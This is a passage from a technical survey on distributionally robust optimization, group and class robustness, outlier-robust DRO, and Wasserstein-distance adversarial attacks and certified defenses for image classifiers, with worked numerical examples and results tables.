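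The main experiments measured average performance instead. The share of problems with at least one correct answer out of eight rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for the Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the one with 4 billion, and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the one with 8 billion. These figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

Extra weight does little for problems on which every answer fails. All the answers then have the same score, so GRPO has no better answer to reinforce, and the weight multiplies a gradient close to zero. The gradient is also close to zero in a classifier that already fits every training example, but there it is because the examples are solved. Early in training, the weights were larger for bins where some answers succeed and others fail, which had higher success rates than the typical problem.

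### Accurate groups can still be fragile

High worst-group accuracy does not protect a classifier against perturbations. The four-point classifier has 100% worst-group accuracy however we divide the points into groups. But if the point at 0.2 is its own group, that group's accuracy under attack is zero at ε = 0.5.

A classifier can be robust to adversarial perturbations and still have poor worst-group accuracy. Suppose a classifier for Waterbirds uses only the background, which we represent as −5 for land and 5 for water, with a threshold at 0. An adversary who can move this number by at most 0.5 can't change any prediction. The classifier's accuracy under attack is therefore the same as its ordinary accuracy, 95% on the training set, but its worst-group accuracy is zero.

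### Unequal robustness across classes

Adversarial training minimizes an average over all the data, so it can leave one class much less robust than another, even if both are equally common. In a one-dimensional example, a narrow Gaussian class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and a wide one has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The classifier predicts the wide class above some threshold, and the adversary can move each input by up to 0.5. The table shows the best threshold for each of four objectives, followed by the error on the narrow class and the error on the wide class.

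| What training minimizes | Threshold | Ordinary errors | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ordinary error | −0.34 | 4.8%, 12.1% | 12.3%, 17.9% |
| Average adversarial error | −0.08 | 2.8%, 14.9% | 7.8%, 21.5% |
| Worst class's ordinary error | −0.67 | 9.1%, 9.1% | 20.2%, 13.9% |
| Worst class's adversarial error | −0.50 | 6.7%, 10.6% | 15.9%, 15.9% |

Replacing ordinary training with adversarial training lowers the average error under attack from 15.1% to 14.6%, but it raises the wide class's error from 17.9% to 21.5%. The attack pushes the classes closer together, and the narrow class has more examples near the boundary, so moving the threshold to the right corrects more errors in the narrow class than it adds in the wide class. The gap between the two classes' error rates also widens on clean inputs.

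Group DRO on ordinary errors makes the classes equal only without an attack. Equalizing them under attack requires applying group DRO to the adversarial loss, with the classes as groups:

minimize over θ:  max over classes g of the average over class g of max { ℓ(θ; x̃, y) : d(x̃, x) ≤ ε }

In the example, this is the same as adversarial training with a weight of 2/3 on the wide class and 1/3 on the narrow one. It lowers the worst class's error under attack from 21.5% to 15.9% and raises the average error from 14.6% to 15.9%. Because adversarial training is equivalent to DRO over a W∞ ball, the adversary can move each class's distribution by up to ε in W∞ and then mix the classes in any proportions.

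Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, combine the two adversaries in a similar way, with a W₁ ball around each group. They train using the penalty method of Sinha and colleagues with group DRO's weight updates, so the group weights follow the penalized losses under attack. They tested the method on financial data and measured each group's accuracy on held-out examples, but not under attack.

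For deep networks, class weights probably need to be paired with careful regularization, as group weights do. If a network fits the attacked training examples of every class, the weights have little effect, even if some classes remain vulnerable to attack on new images. Robust overfitting makes this a realistic risk.

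## Over-pessimism, outliers and the choice of radius

Worst-case training can prepare a model for distributions that will never occur. This happens even with perfect data if the uncertainty set is too large or has the wrong shape. Even when the set is the right size, training can give the most influence to corrupted examples, because they tend to have high losses.

The earlier example with 90% of the data at −1 and 10% at 1 illustrates the first fault. DRO with a chi-square ball of radius 9 gave θ = 0, where everyone has a loss of 1. Suppose the minority will never exceed 20% of the population. Then θ = −1, the solution from ordinary training, has an expected loss of at most 0.4 and always beats the DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues objected to divergence balls because they can lead to a model optimized for an implausible worst case. When the loss is the error rate, DRO may even produce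 the same classifier as ordinary training.

### Two wrong labels in a hundred

To illustrate the second fault, sensitivity to outliers, suppose 98 examples have a loss of 1 and two mislabeled ones have a loss of 50. The average loss is 1.98, but the average of the worst 5% is (50 + 50 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 20.6, and about 97% of that comes from the two mislabeled examples.

Training depends on the slope of the loss rather than its size. For an example with logistic loss ℓ, the slope with respect to the model's score is 1 − e^(−ℓ), which is 0.63 at a loss of 1 and almost exactly 1 at a loss of 50. The last column shows the two bad examples' share of the total slope.

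| Objective | Value | Share of the value | Share of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.98 | 51% | 3% |
| Chi-square DRO, r = 1 | 8.84 | 90% | 23% |
| Worst 5% (CVaR) | 20.6 | 97% | 51% |

Ordinary training mostly ignores the two wrong labels, while CVaR devotes half of its effort to them.

### Discarding before taking the worst case

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found that DRO performed relatively poorly on large real datasets and was severely unstable. They traced both problems to outliers through an experiment on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. DRO performed better and more stably after they removed the examples that an ordinary model fit worst, and it got worse again after they flipped some labels.

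Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO), puts a minimum inside the worst case:

minimize over θ:  min over P′ of sup { E_Q[ℓ] : Q in the ball around P′ }

where P′ is any distribution left after removing a fraction δ of the training data's mass. The minimum removes the examples that raise the worst case most, which are those with the highest losses. Each training step therefore does the following:

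1. Draw a batch and compute the loss on each example.
2. Discard the fraction δ with the highest losses.
3. Compute the worst-case weights for the rest and update θ.

A discarded example can return later, because each step selects examples again. In the case above, discarding two examples lowers the worst-5% average from 20.6 to 1. Discarding only one lowers it to 10.9, so setting δ too low loses much of the benefit.

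Zhai and colleagues applied the filter to CVaR and chi-square DRO and report better subgroup accuracy and more stable training on large modern datasets. On CelebA, the best fraction to filter out was only about 0.5%. They used group labels to choose settings, so the results don't show how well the method works when the groups are unknown.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) also object, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, that DORO's guarantees concern the exact minimizer of its objective, and that nobody has shown the batch procedure gets close to it. Researchers have nonetheless reused the idea. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds DORO's filter to a smoother form of DRO and proves a convergence result for the combination. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026)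 addresses subpopulation shift and outliers together for survival models, which predict the time until an event such as death.

### Rare examples and wrong ones

The filter can also discard valid examples. Suppose the two examples with a loss of 50 are correctly labeled and belong to a rare group that the model handles badly. All 100 losses are the same as before, so any method that uses only the losses must treat the two situations identically. CVaR protects the rare group but also fits mislabeled examples, while DORO ignores both.

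In CelebA, filtering out the 0.5% of training images with the highest loss removes about 814 images, which in the worst case could include more than half of the blond men. Just Train Twice makes the opposite assumption, that high-loss examples deserve more weight.

Distinguishing erroneous examples from valid but hard ones requires information other than the loss, such as group labels or a manual check of a sample of the discarded examples. Group DRO is also less sensitive to scattered errors because it averages the loss within each group, but this helps less in small groups. If every example has a loss of 1 and two of those losses rise to 50, the average rises to 2.96 in a group of 50 and to 25.5 in a group of four.

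### Outliers and transport distance

A point's location is another source of information. Wasserstein distances are very sensitive to far-off points. If 1% of the data lies 1,000 units from where it should be, W₁ is 10 and W₂ is 100. A ball large enough to contain the true distribution would then also let the adversary move the good data a long way.

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, measure distance only after removing the worst part:

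W_p^δ(P, Q) = min { W_p(P′, Q) : total variation between P′ and P is at most δ }

With δ = 0.01, the distance in the example falls to 0. *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (2020) had made the same point about a related distance, which an adversary cannot inflate arbitrarily by choosing the outliers.

If DRO uses this distance, the ball around the data contains every distribution that differs from the data in a fraction δ of its mass, including ones that put this mass arbitrarily far away. The worst-case expected loss is then usually infinite if the loss has no upper limit. Nietert and colleagues therefore also require Q to have a limited spread, for example a variance of at most 1 in every direction. Their computable version first estimates the center of the data with a trimmed mean and then limits Q's average squared distance from it. For many convex losses, this gives a convex program.

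Let G be the steepest slope of the best model's loss in the data, and d the number of dimensions. For W₁, the expected loss of the fitted model exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times

G (ε + √(dδ))

and no method can improve on this order in general. With 1% of the data corrupted and 100 dimensions, √(dδ) is 1, as large as the standard deviation of a coordinate. If the loss depends on the data only through k linear combinations of the coordinates, k replaces d, and for k = 1 the term falls to 0.1.

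Their main experiments are small linear regressions. In one, with 10 dimensions and 10 to 100 examples, they corrupted a tenth of the data by multiplying the inputs by 8 and the outputs by −64. The method had a low excess loss when it was given the true corrupted fraction or twice that fraction. Knowing the size of the small perturbations and either the corrupted fraction or the spread of the clean data, each up to a constant factor, is enough to match the theoretical bound.

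Unbalanced transport replaces the fixed fraction δ with a penalty for creating or destroying mass, which ordinary transport does not allow. *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation* (2020) turns this into a weighted transport problem in which outliers get low weights, because their transport cost exceeds the penalty. *On making optimal transport robust to all outliers* (2022) gives the same intuition. Wang and colleagues built a DRO method on unbalanced transport in 2024. According to Li and colleagues, it did better on contaminated data than standard Wasserstein DRO and the method of Nietert and colleagues, but had no error bound.

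### Separating corruption from shift

Li and colleagues argue that these methods wrongly combine corruption and shift by using a single ball around the corrupted data. Corruption happens before training and shift happens after it, so they say a method should undo the corruption and prepare for the shift. As ε goes to 0, the objective of Nietert and colleagues becomes a form of CVaR that averages the highest 1 − δ share of the losses. In the example with 100 losses and δ = 0.02, this average leaves out two of the good examples and equals 2.0, slightly more than the ordinary average, whereas DORO leaves out the two bad ones.

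This criticism seems strongest for mislabeled points in the middle of the data, because the limit on spread restrains distant outliers but not them.

Li and colleagues instead seek the model that minimizes the worst-case loss over a W₁ ball around the clean distribution, using data in which an adversary has replaced a fraction δ of the examples. They consider linear models with a label-preserving cost and convex losses of limited slope, such as the hinge and logistic losses. For these models, the worst-case loss equals the average loss plus ε‖w‖∗, as in the section on shared budgets. Since ε‖w‖∗ doesn't depend on the data, only the average loss has to be protected from corrupted examples.

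Their algorithm repeatedly needs a weighted average of the inputs, which outliers could distort. It computes this average robustly, by finding the direction in which the points vary most and reducing the weight of those farthest out along it. Wrong labels do limited damage because the slope of the loss is limited. With roughly (d log d)/δ examples, the worst-case loss of the fitted model exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times

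σ G ‖w*‖ √δ

where σ² is the largest variance of the inputs in any direction, G is now the steepest slope of the loss in the model's score, and w* is the best weight vector. The dimension affects how much data the method needs but not the final error. At δ = 0.01, √δ is 0.1, and collecting more data with the same share of corruption doesn't reduce it. The proof covers no neural networks, and extending it to nonconvex losses is an open problem.

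### How fast the radius can shrink

Even with clean data, the modeler has to choose the radius ε. The cautious choice is to make the ball large enough that it almost certainly contains the true distribution P. The radius this requires shrinks like n^(−1/d) in high dimension, as with the W∞ balls discussed earlier. With only ten features, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data.

The requirement is so strict because W₁ compares two distributions on every function whose slope is at most 1, and many of these are far more irregular than a linear model's loss. For a linear model with weights w, the average loss on the sample typically differs from the average loss under P by at most ‖w‖√(d/n), up to constants. The W₁ objective adds ε‖w‖∗ to the sample average, so an ε of order √(d/n) is roughly enough to make the objective an upper bound on the true loss, even when P lies far outside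 the ball. With ten features and 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, the ball needs a radius of 0.40 to contain P, but a radius of about 0.03 is enough for this bound. Nietert and colleagues cite a more general result by Gao, which allows radii of order 1/√n if P satisfies a condition that is hard to check in practice.

These shrinking radii protect only against overfitting. Protecting against a change in the population requires a fixed radius, as with f-divergence balls, and so does protecting against an attacker. Birrell and Shen classify earlier guarantees for Wasserstein DRO by whether the radius shrinks or stays fixed, and treat the fixed radius as the right one for adversarial training.

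Practitioners usually choose the radius by cross-validation, training with several values on part of the data and keeping the value that does best on the rest. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, search from 10⁻⁶ to 10, with values near 1/√n around the middle of the range. Cross-validation works for overfitting, but it can't reveal how large a future shift will be, because the held-out data come from the same distribution as the training data. Choosing a radius for such a shift requires validation data that are themselves shifted or attacked, or knowledge of the application.

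### Wrong labels and oversized attacks in adversarial training

Adversarial training applies each label to a larger region around its example, without reweighting the examples. Suppose there are examples every 0.1 along a line, all of them truly positive, but the one at 5 is labeled "negative". An ordinary classifier can fit this label by outputting "negative" only very close to 5. With ε = 0.5, a classifier that fits it under attack must output "negative" from 4.5 to 5.5, which makes 20 correctly labeled neighbors fail under attack. The best classifier therefore outputs "positive" throughout and gets only the mislabeled example wrong.

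Dense data therefore protect adversarial training from isolated wrong labels, but images are too far apart for this. At the usual Euclidean radius of 0.5, a network can predict the wrong label throughout the ball around a mislabeled CIFAR-10 image without affecting any other training image. In *Outlier Robust Adversarial Training*, Shu Hu and colleagues (2023) train against attacks with a rank-based loss designed to resist outliers.

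An ε that carries examples across the true boundary does harm even if every label is right. Let the true class be positive above 0 and negative below. Positives make up 80% of the data, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and negatives make up 20%, spread evenly from −1 to 0. With ε = 0.3:

| Threshold | Ordinary error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the true rule) | 0% | 30% |
| −0.3 | 6% | 12% |

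Adversarial training at this radius yields the threshold at −0.3, which misclassifies 30% of the negatives, the rarer class, even without an attack. The true rule's 30% adversarial error is misleading because the perturbations change the inputs' true class, as when the handwritten 3 becomes an 8.

Increasing ε does not cure robust overfitting either. Selvi and colleagues attribute this to the W∞ ball allowing no uncertainty about labels, and to the radius needed for a meaningful statistical guarantee typically being too large.

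### Intersecting two balls

Their alternative keeps the attack radius ε fixed and adds a W₁ ball of radius ε₁ to account for the limited sample. If labels are fixed and both adversaries use the same distance, the objective for logistic regression combines the two formulas for linear classifiers:

(1/n) Σᵢ L(mᵢ − ε‖w‖∗) + ε₁‖w‖∗

In their experiments, the W₁ adversary can also change labels at a finite cost.

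The W₁ ball may still contain many implausible distributions. Selvi and colleagues shrink the set with an auxiliary dataset, such as synthetic data or data from a related population. They draw a second ball, of radius ε₂, around the auxiliary data and restrict the adversary to distributions in both balls. Suppose all the real data are at 0, all the auxiliary data are at 3, and both radii are 2. The mean can range from −2 to 2 in the first ball and from 1 to 5 in the second, so it must be between 1 and 2 in the intersection.

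The guarantee requires both balls to contain P. The second radius, ε₂, must therefore cover the distance between the real and auxiliary populations as well as the sampling error. This distance is usually unknown, so Selvi and colleagues choose both radii by cross-validation and discard pairs for which the balls don't intersect. Because ε₂ can't shrink to 0, the auxiliary data are useful mainly when real data are scarce.

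Computing the exact worst case over the intersection is NP-hard even with one example in each dataset. The method instead solves a convex approximation that overestimates the worst case and can ignore the auxiliary data if they don't help.

They tested the method on ten small standard datasets with Euclidean attacks of radius 0.05. They trained on 15% of each dataset and fitted a synthetic data generator to another 45%. They also trained classifiers to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, using 1,000 MNIST images and 1,000 auxiliary images by other writers. The table shows test error, and its first column gives the average over the ten datasets.

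| Method | Ten datasets | Digits, no attack | Digits, Euclidean 0.5 | Digits, pixel change 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.2% | 1.55% | 99.93% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 21.7% | 1.55% | 3.36% | 2.60% |
| Adversarial, auxiliary data mixed in | 19.3% | 1.19% | 2.54% | 2.38% |
| Adversarial, W₁ ball | 17.8% | 0.64% | 2.40% | 2.20% |
| Adversarial, two balls | 16.3% | 0.53% | 2.12% | 1.95% |

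The intersection had the lowest error on all ten datasets. Most of the improvement over adversarial training comes from the first W₁ ball, which needs no auxiliary data. That ball acts much like a weight penalty, but the comparison does not include logistic regression with an ordinary, well-tuned weight penalty, so it may overstate the benefit of DRO.

The method is also the slowest of the five. Its program has a set of constraints for every combination of a real example, an auxiliary example and a possible label, which comes to two million sets for the digits.

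## Wasserstein distance between images as a threat model

"Wasserstein attack" has two meanings in this literature. In Wasserstein DRO, and in the test attacks of Bai and colleagues and Le and colleagues, the adversary moves the weight of whole examples from one image to another. In 2019, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter instead treated a single image as a distribution of brightness over its pixels, and their attacker moves brightness within that image.

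| | Wasserstein DRO | Wong, Schmidt and Kolter |
|---|---|---|
| What carries mass | Each example in a dataset | Each pixel in an image |
| Where mass moves | From one image to another | From one pixel to another |
| What a move costs | Depends on the distance between images | Depends on the distance between pixels |
| Budget | Shared by the dataset, if the order is finite | Separate for each image |

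### Three pixels

The W₁ distance between two images is the smallest Σ ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ needed to turn one into the other, where Πᵢⱼ is the amount of brightness moved from pixel i to pixel j and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between those pixels. Papers usually divide this by the image's total brightness, so a limit of ε = 0.005 lets an attacker move 0.5% of the brightness by one pixel, or 0.25% by two.

Take a row of three pixels, one unit apart, with values (1, 0, 0):

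| Altered image | Wasserstein distance | Largest pixel change (ℓ∞) | Euclidean distance (ℓ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| (0.9, 0, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |

The ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ distances don't depend on how far brightness moves, and they can be very large for a tiny shift. In a row of 100 pixels that alternate between white and black, moving the pattern by one pixel changes every value by 1, the largest change possible under either measure. The Wasserstein distance is only 1, because no brightness moves more than one pixel. Blurring also produces a small Wasserstein distance, since it spreads each pixel's brightness over its close neighbors.

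No transport plan can turn (1, 0, 0) into (0.5, 0, 0), because half of the brightness would have to disappear. As *Particle picking with an earth mover's seminorm* (2026) explains, a coupling exists only between images of equal total mass, so researchers typically normalize images first. Normalization makes these two images identical, so their distance is 0. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) exploited this in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* by dividing every pixel value of the MNIST test images by 30. The dimmed images were all at distance 0 from the originals, but the network that Wong, Schmidt and Kolter had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of them.

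Their correction requires the altered image to have the same total brightness as the original, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Subramanyam's *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense* instead uses unbalanced transport, which allows brightness to be added or removed with a penalty.

### The original attack

The attack is PGD with a new projection. After each gradient step, it looks for the image inside the Wasserstein ball closest to the altered image in Euclidean distance. This requires searching over transport plans, which have 1,024² (about a million) entries for each color channel of a CIFAR-10 image.

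Wong, Schmidt and Kolter reduced the computation in two ways. Their attack moves brightness only within a color channel and only inside a small window around each pixel. With a 5 × 5 window, a plan has at most 25,600 nonzero entries per channel. They also added an entropy term, h Σ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ, which gives the best plan a simple form:

Πᵢⱼ = aᵢ bⱼ exp(−γCᵢⱼ/h)

Here γ is again the price per unit of transport cost. The projection starts from a guess and repeats three updates, known as Sinkhorn iterations:

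1. Set each aᵢ so that pixel i sends out exactly the brightness it has.
2. Set each bⱼ to bring the resulting image as close to the altered one as the entropy term allows.
3. Adjust γ to keep the plan within the budget.

*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) showed that this attack was missing most of the errors. Adversarial training against the attack seemed to work very well when tested with the same attack. In the paper's results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.005, an ordinary network had 65.6% accuracy under the attack and an adversarially trained one had 81.0%, almost the same as its clean accuracy of 81.7%.

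### Why the projection fell short

The entropy term biases the optimization toward plans that spread brightness widely, even when spreading doesn't change the image. Suppose all three pixels have a value of 1/3. Leaving everything in place has a transport cost of 0. Sending a third of each pixel's brightness to each of the three positions produces the same image at a transport cost of 8/9. Because the entropy term pushes toward the second plan, the optimization can use up the budget without changing the image.

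Wu and colleagues tested the Sinkhorn projection on two random 20 × 20 images 0.797 apart. Projecting one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should give an image at distance 0.5, but the Sinkhorn projection gave distances between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on the weight of the entropy term. With a radius of 1, the image was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the projection still pulled it to a distance between 0.356 and 0.555. An attack that takes small steps therefore stays very close to the original image. A smaller entropy weight reduces the error, but the computation fails numerically if the weight is too small.

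Their main attack drops the entropy term and applies the gradient step to the plan instead of the image. For a fixed penalty weight γ, the projection splits into a separate small problem for each pixel, which a standard sorting method solves exactly. The attack finds γ by bisection, raising it if the plan exceeds the budget and lowering it otherwise, and about 15 rounds are enough. A second attack uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which needs no projection. At each step it finds the plan within the budget that most increases a linear approximation of the loss, and moves part of the way towards it. It keeps a very small entropy term because otherwise several plans can be equally good.

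The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 0.005.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained against the original attack | Trained against Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 81.7% | 82.6% |
| Original | 65.6% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Exact projection | 3.4% | 42.2% | 56.8% |
| Frank-Wolfe | 3.7% | 41.2% | 62.6% |

Adversarial training still helps, but far less than it appeared to under the original attack. The last two columns differ in training radius as well as attack. The Frank-Wolfe network was trained at exactly the test radius, and the other at radii from 0.01 to 0.38.

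On MNIST, training against the weak Sinkhorn attack made the network less robust. Under the exact projection attack at ε = 0.1, an ordinary network kept 63.4% accuracy, while the adversarially trained one kept 1.1%. The trained network seems to have learned to resist only the perturbations that the Sinkhorn projection produces. A network trained against the Frank-Wolfe attack kept 92.6%.

Even a radius of 0.005 allows large changes to a few pixels. A CIFAR-10 image whose values average 0.5 has a total brightness of 1,536, so the attacker can move 7.7 units of brightness by one pixel. Moving 7 units from white pixels to black neighbors changes 14 values by 1, a Euclidean distance of 3.7, which is more than seven times the usual attack radius of 0.5. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that their strongest perturbations are very sparse.

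### Keeping pixel values in range

Attacks that limit each pixel's change usually finish by clipping values to between 0 and 1. Clipping the result of a Wasserstein attack removes brightness, so the image may no longer be in the ball. Without a correction, the exact-projection attack on MNIST at ε = 0.5 produced pixel values as high as 4.1, with up to 15.8% of an image's brightness above the limit. Wu and colleagues therefore end with another projection that keeps the image within both the pixel limit and the budget. This makes the attack valid but weaker. At ε = 0.1, it raised the ordinary MNIST network's accuracy under attack from 42.6% to the 63.4% given above.

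Hu, Salman and colleagues found the same problem, and appliedAI, a German AI institute, says they did so independently. In their tests, strong attacks exceeded the budget by 50% on average after clipping. They built the pixel limit into the Sinkhorn iterations, took larger steps, and followed the gradient itself instead of only its sign. At a radius of about 0.1, these changes cut the accuracy of Wong, Schmidt and Kolter's trained CIFAR-10 network from 82% to 20%.

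Their projection still contains an entropy term, and it probably misses many errors. At a radius of about 0.005, their attack left the trained network with 76% accuracy, compared with 42% under exact projection. The two papers combine color channels differently, so the radii aren't strictly comparable, but the attack of Hu, Salman and colleagues left accuracy at 58% even at four times that radius.

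### Protection against real shifts and blurs

This threat model is appealing partly because it might cover natural changes to images. Hu, Salman and colleagues found that increasing the shift of MNIST digits from 5% to 20% of the image's width raised the Wasserstein distance roughly in proportion, from 1.0 to 4.2, while the Euclidean distance only doubled, from 5.2 to 10.3. Once the shifted digit barely overlaps the original, moving it farther hardly changes the Euclidean distance.

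They then tested whether adversarial training with their attack protects a CIFAR-10 network against these changes:

| Change | Wasserstein distance | Ordinary training | Wasserstein training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Shift by 20% of the width | 3.7 | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Rotation by 20° | 2.8 | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Blur, 3 pixels wide | 0.8 | 35.1% | 69.5% |
| Blur, 7 pixels wide | 2.2 | 15.4% | 24.7% |

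Training helped a great deal against the mild blur and somewhat against the large rotation and the stronger blur. On MNIST, the trained network did worse than the ordinary one on eight of the nine transformations, which were shifts, rotations and blurs.

The distances explain much of this. Even the mild blur is at a distance of 0.8 from the original, which is 160 times the radius at which ordinary networks already fail (0.005). A ball large enough to contain it also lets the attacker move 80% of the brightness by one pixel in any pattern, and no known training method produces a network that withstands that. Hu, Salman and colleagues trained at radii that grew to 10, but their MNIST network had only 14% accuracy under attack at a radius of about 1. They suggest restricting the attacker to smooth movements, in which neighboring pixels move in similar ways. The obvious constraint of this kind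 is not convex, and they leave the problem open.

### Certificates from flows between neighbors

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, gave the first certified defense. They describe a change to an image by the flow of brightness between adjacent pixels. In the three-pixel row there are two flows, δ₁ from the first pixel to the second and δ₂ from the second to the third:

(x₁, x₂, x₃) → (x₁ − δ₁, x₂ + δ₁ − δ₂, x₃ + δ₂)

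Changing the image (1, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0.1, 0) takes flows of 0.1 and 0, and changing (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1) takes flows of 1 and 1. In both cases, the Wasserstein distance is |δ₁| + |δ₂|. In two dimensions, many flows can produce the same change, and the smallest total flow equals the W₁ distance if the distance between pixels is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between them.

This turns the problem into one that randomized smoothing can handle. The defense adds random Laplace noise with standard deviation σ to every flow, classifies many noisy copies of the image, and outputs the most common label. Suppose that label has probability p. Changing the flows by a total of ρ can change the probability of any label by at most a factor of e^(√2ρ/σ). The label therefore can't change as long as p, divided by this factor, is at least 1 − p multiplied by it. After conversion to Euclidean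 distance between pixels, which costs another factor of √2, the certified radius is

(σ/4) × ln(p / (1 − p))

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.995, the radius is 0.0132, which is also the best median certified radius that Levine and Feizi report for MNIST. They could certify the correct label at this radius for half of the test images.

| Dataset | σ | Accuracy without attack | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
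| MNIST | 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0002 | 77.6% | 0.000223 |

More noise doesn't help, because the network can no longer classify the images reliably. At σ = 0.05 on MNIST, accuracy falls to 74.2% and the median radius to 0. Adding noise to the pixels instead of the flows gave a best median radius of only 0.0062. Flow noise does less damage because flows between pixels inside a region leave its total brightness unchanged. In a square of k × k pixels, only flows across the border change the total, with variance 4kσ², while pixel noise changes it with variance k²σ².

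The median CIFAR-10 certificate covers moving about 0.02% of an image's brightness by one pixel. Levine and Feizi found that the median attack needed a radius about a hundred times larger, but they used the original attack, so the true gap is probably much smaller. An attack with exact projection cuts an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 30.3% at a radius of 0.001, which is less than five times the median certificate.

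*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (Wegel, Assion and colleagues, 2021) uses flows without noise. An image depends linearly on its flows from a fixed reference image, so they can fold this step into the network's first layer and apply existing certification methods to the flows. A simple version also checks impossible images. For example, a flow of 0.1 out of the second pixel of (1, 0, 0) would give that pixel a value of −0.1. Excluding such flows takes more computation but can certify a larger radius. If the certification method is exact, so is the resulting Wasserstein radius.

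### Work since 2021

Research on this threat model seems to have slowed since then. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applied the attack to time series and found that Wasserstein smoothing recovered some accuracy against small attacks but gave no reasonable defense at a distance of about 0.06. The 2025 papers by Bai and colleagues and by Le and colleagues concern the other kind of Wasserstein attack, so the CIFAR-10 figures from 2020 still appear to be the main reference point. The experiments behind them would be worth repeating on modern networks.

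Wasserstein distances between images are still used for other purposes, such as comparing noisy microscope images. Lager, Mordant and Moscovich (2025), in *Quantifying the noise sensitivity of the Wasserstein metric for images*, prove that under random pixel noise, the error in a signed version of W₂ grows with the square root of the noise level, while Euclidean distance grows in proportion to it. The slower growth is an advantage when noise is heavy, but the result does not apply to an attacker who chooses how to move the brightness.

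### One Wasserstein distance inside another

Training against the per-image attack is pointwise adversarial training with an unusual distance. Write W_img for the Wasserstein distance between two images, and set it to infinity if their total brightness differs. The objective is

minimize over θ:  (1/n) Σᵢ max { ℓ(θ; x̃, yᵢ) : W_img(x̃, xᵢ) ≤ ε }

The equivalence theorem for W∞ balls holds for any distance between inputs, as long as both sides use the same one. The objective therefore equals

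minimize over θ:  sup { E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)] : W∞(Pₙ, Q) ≤ ε }

where W∞ measures how far each example moves by W_img and labels stay fixed. The inner distance moves brightness between pixels, and the outer one moves examples between images.

Suppose a dataset consists of the images (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and an attacker changes these images to (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.3, 0.7). The images move by 0.1 and 0.3, so the datasets are 0.3 apart in W∞ but only 0.2 apart in W₁. An attacker limited to ε = 0.2 per image can't make this change, because the second image moves too far, even though the first moves less than the limit allows. Within each image, however, the limit applies to all the pixels together, so the attacker can leave most of them alone and concentrate the change on a few.
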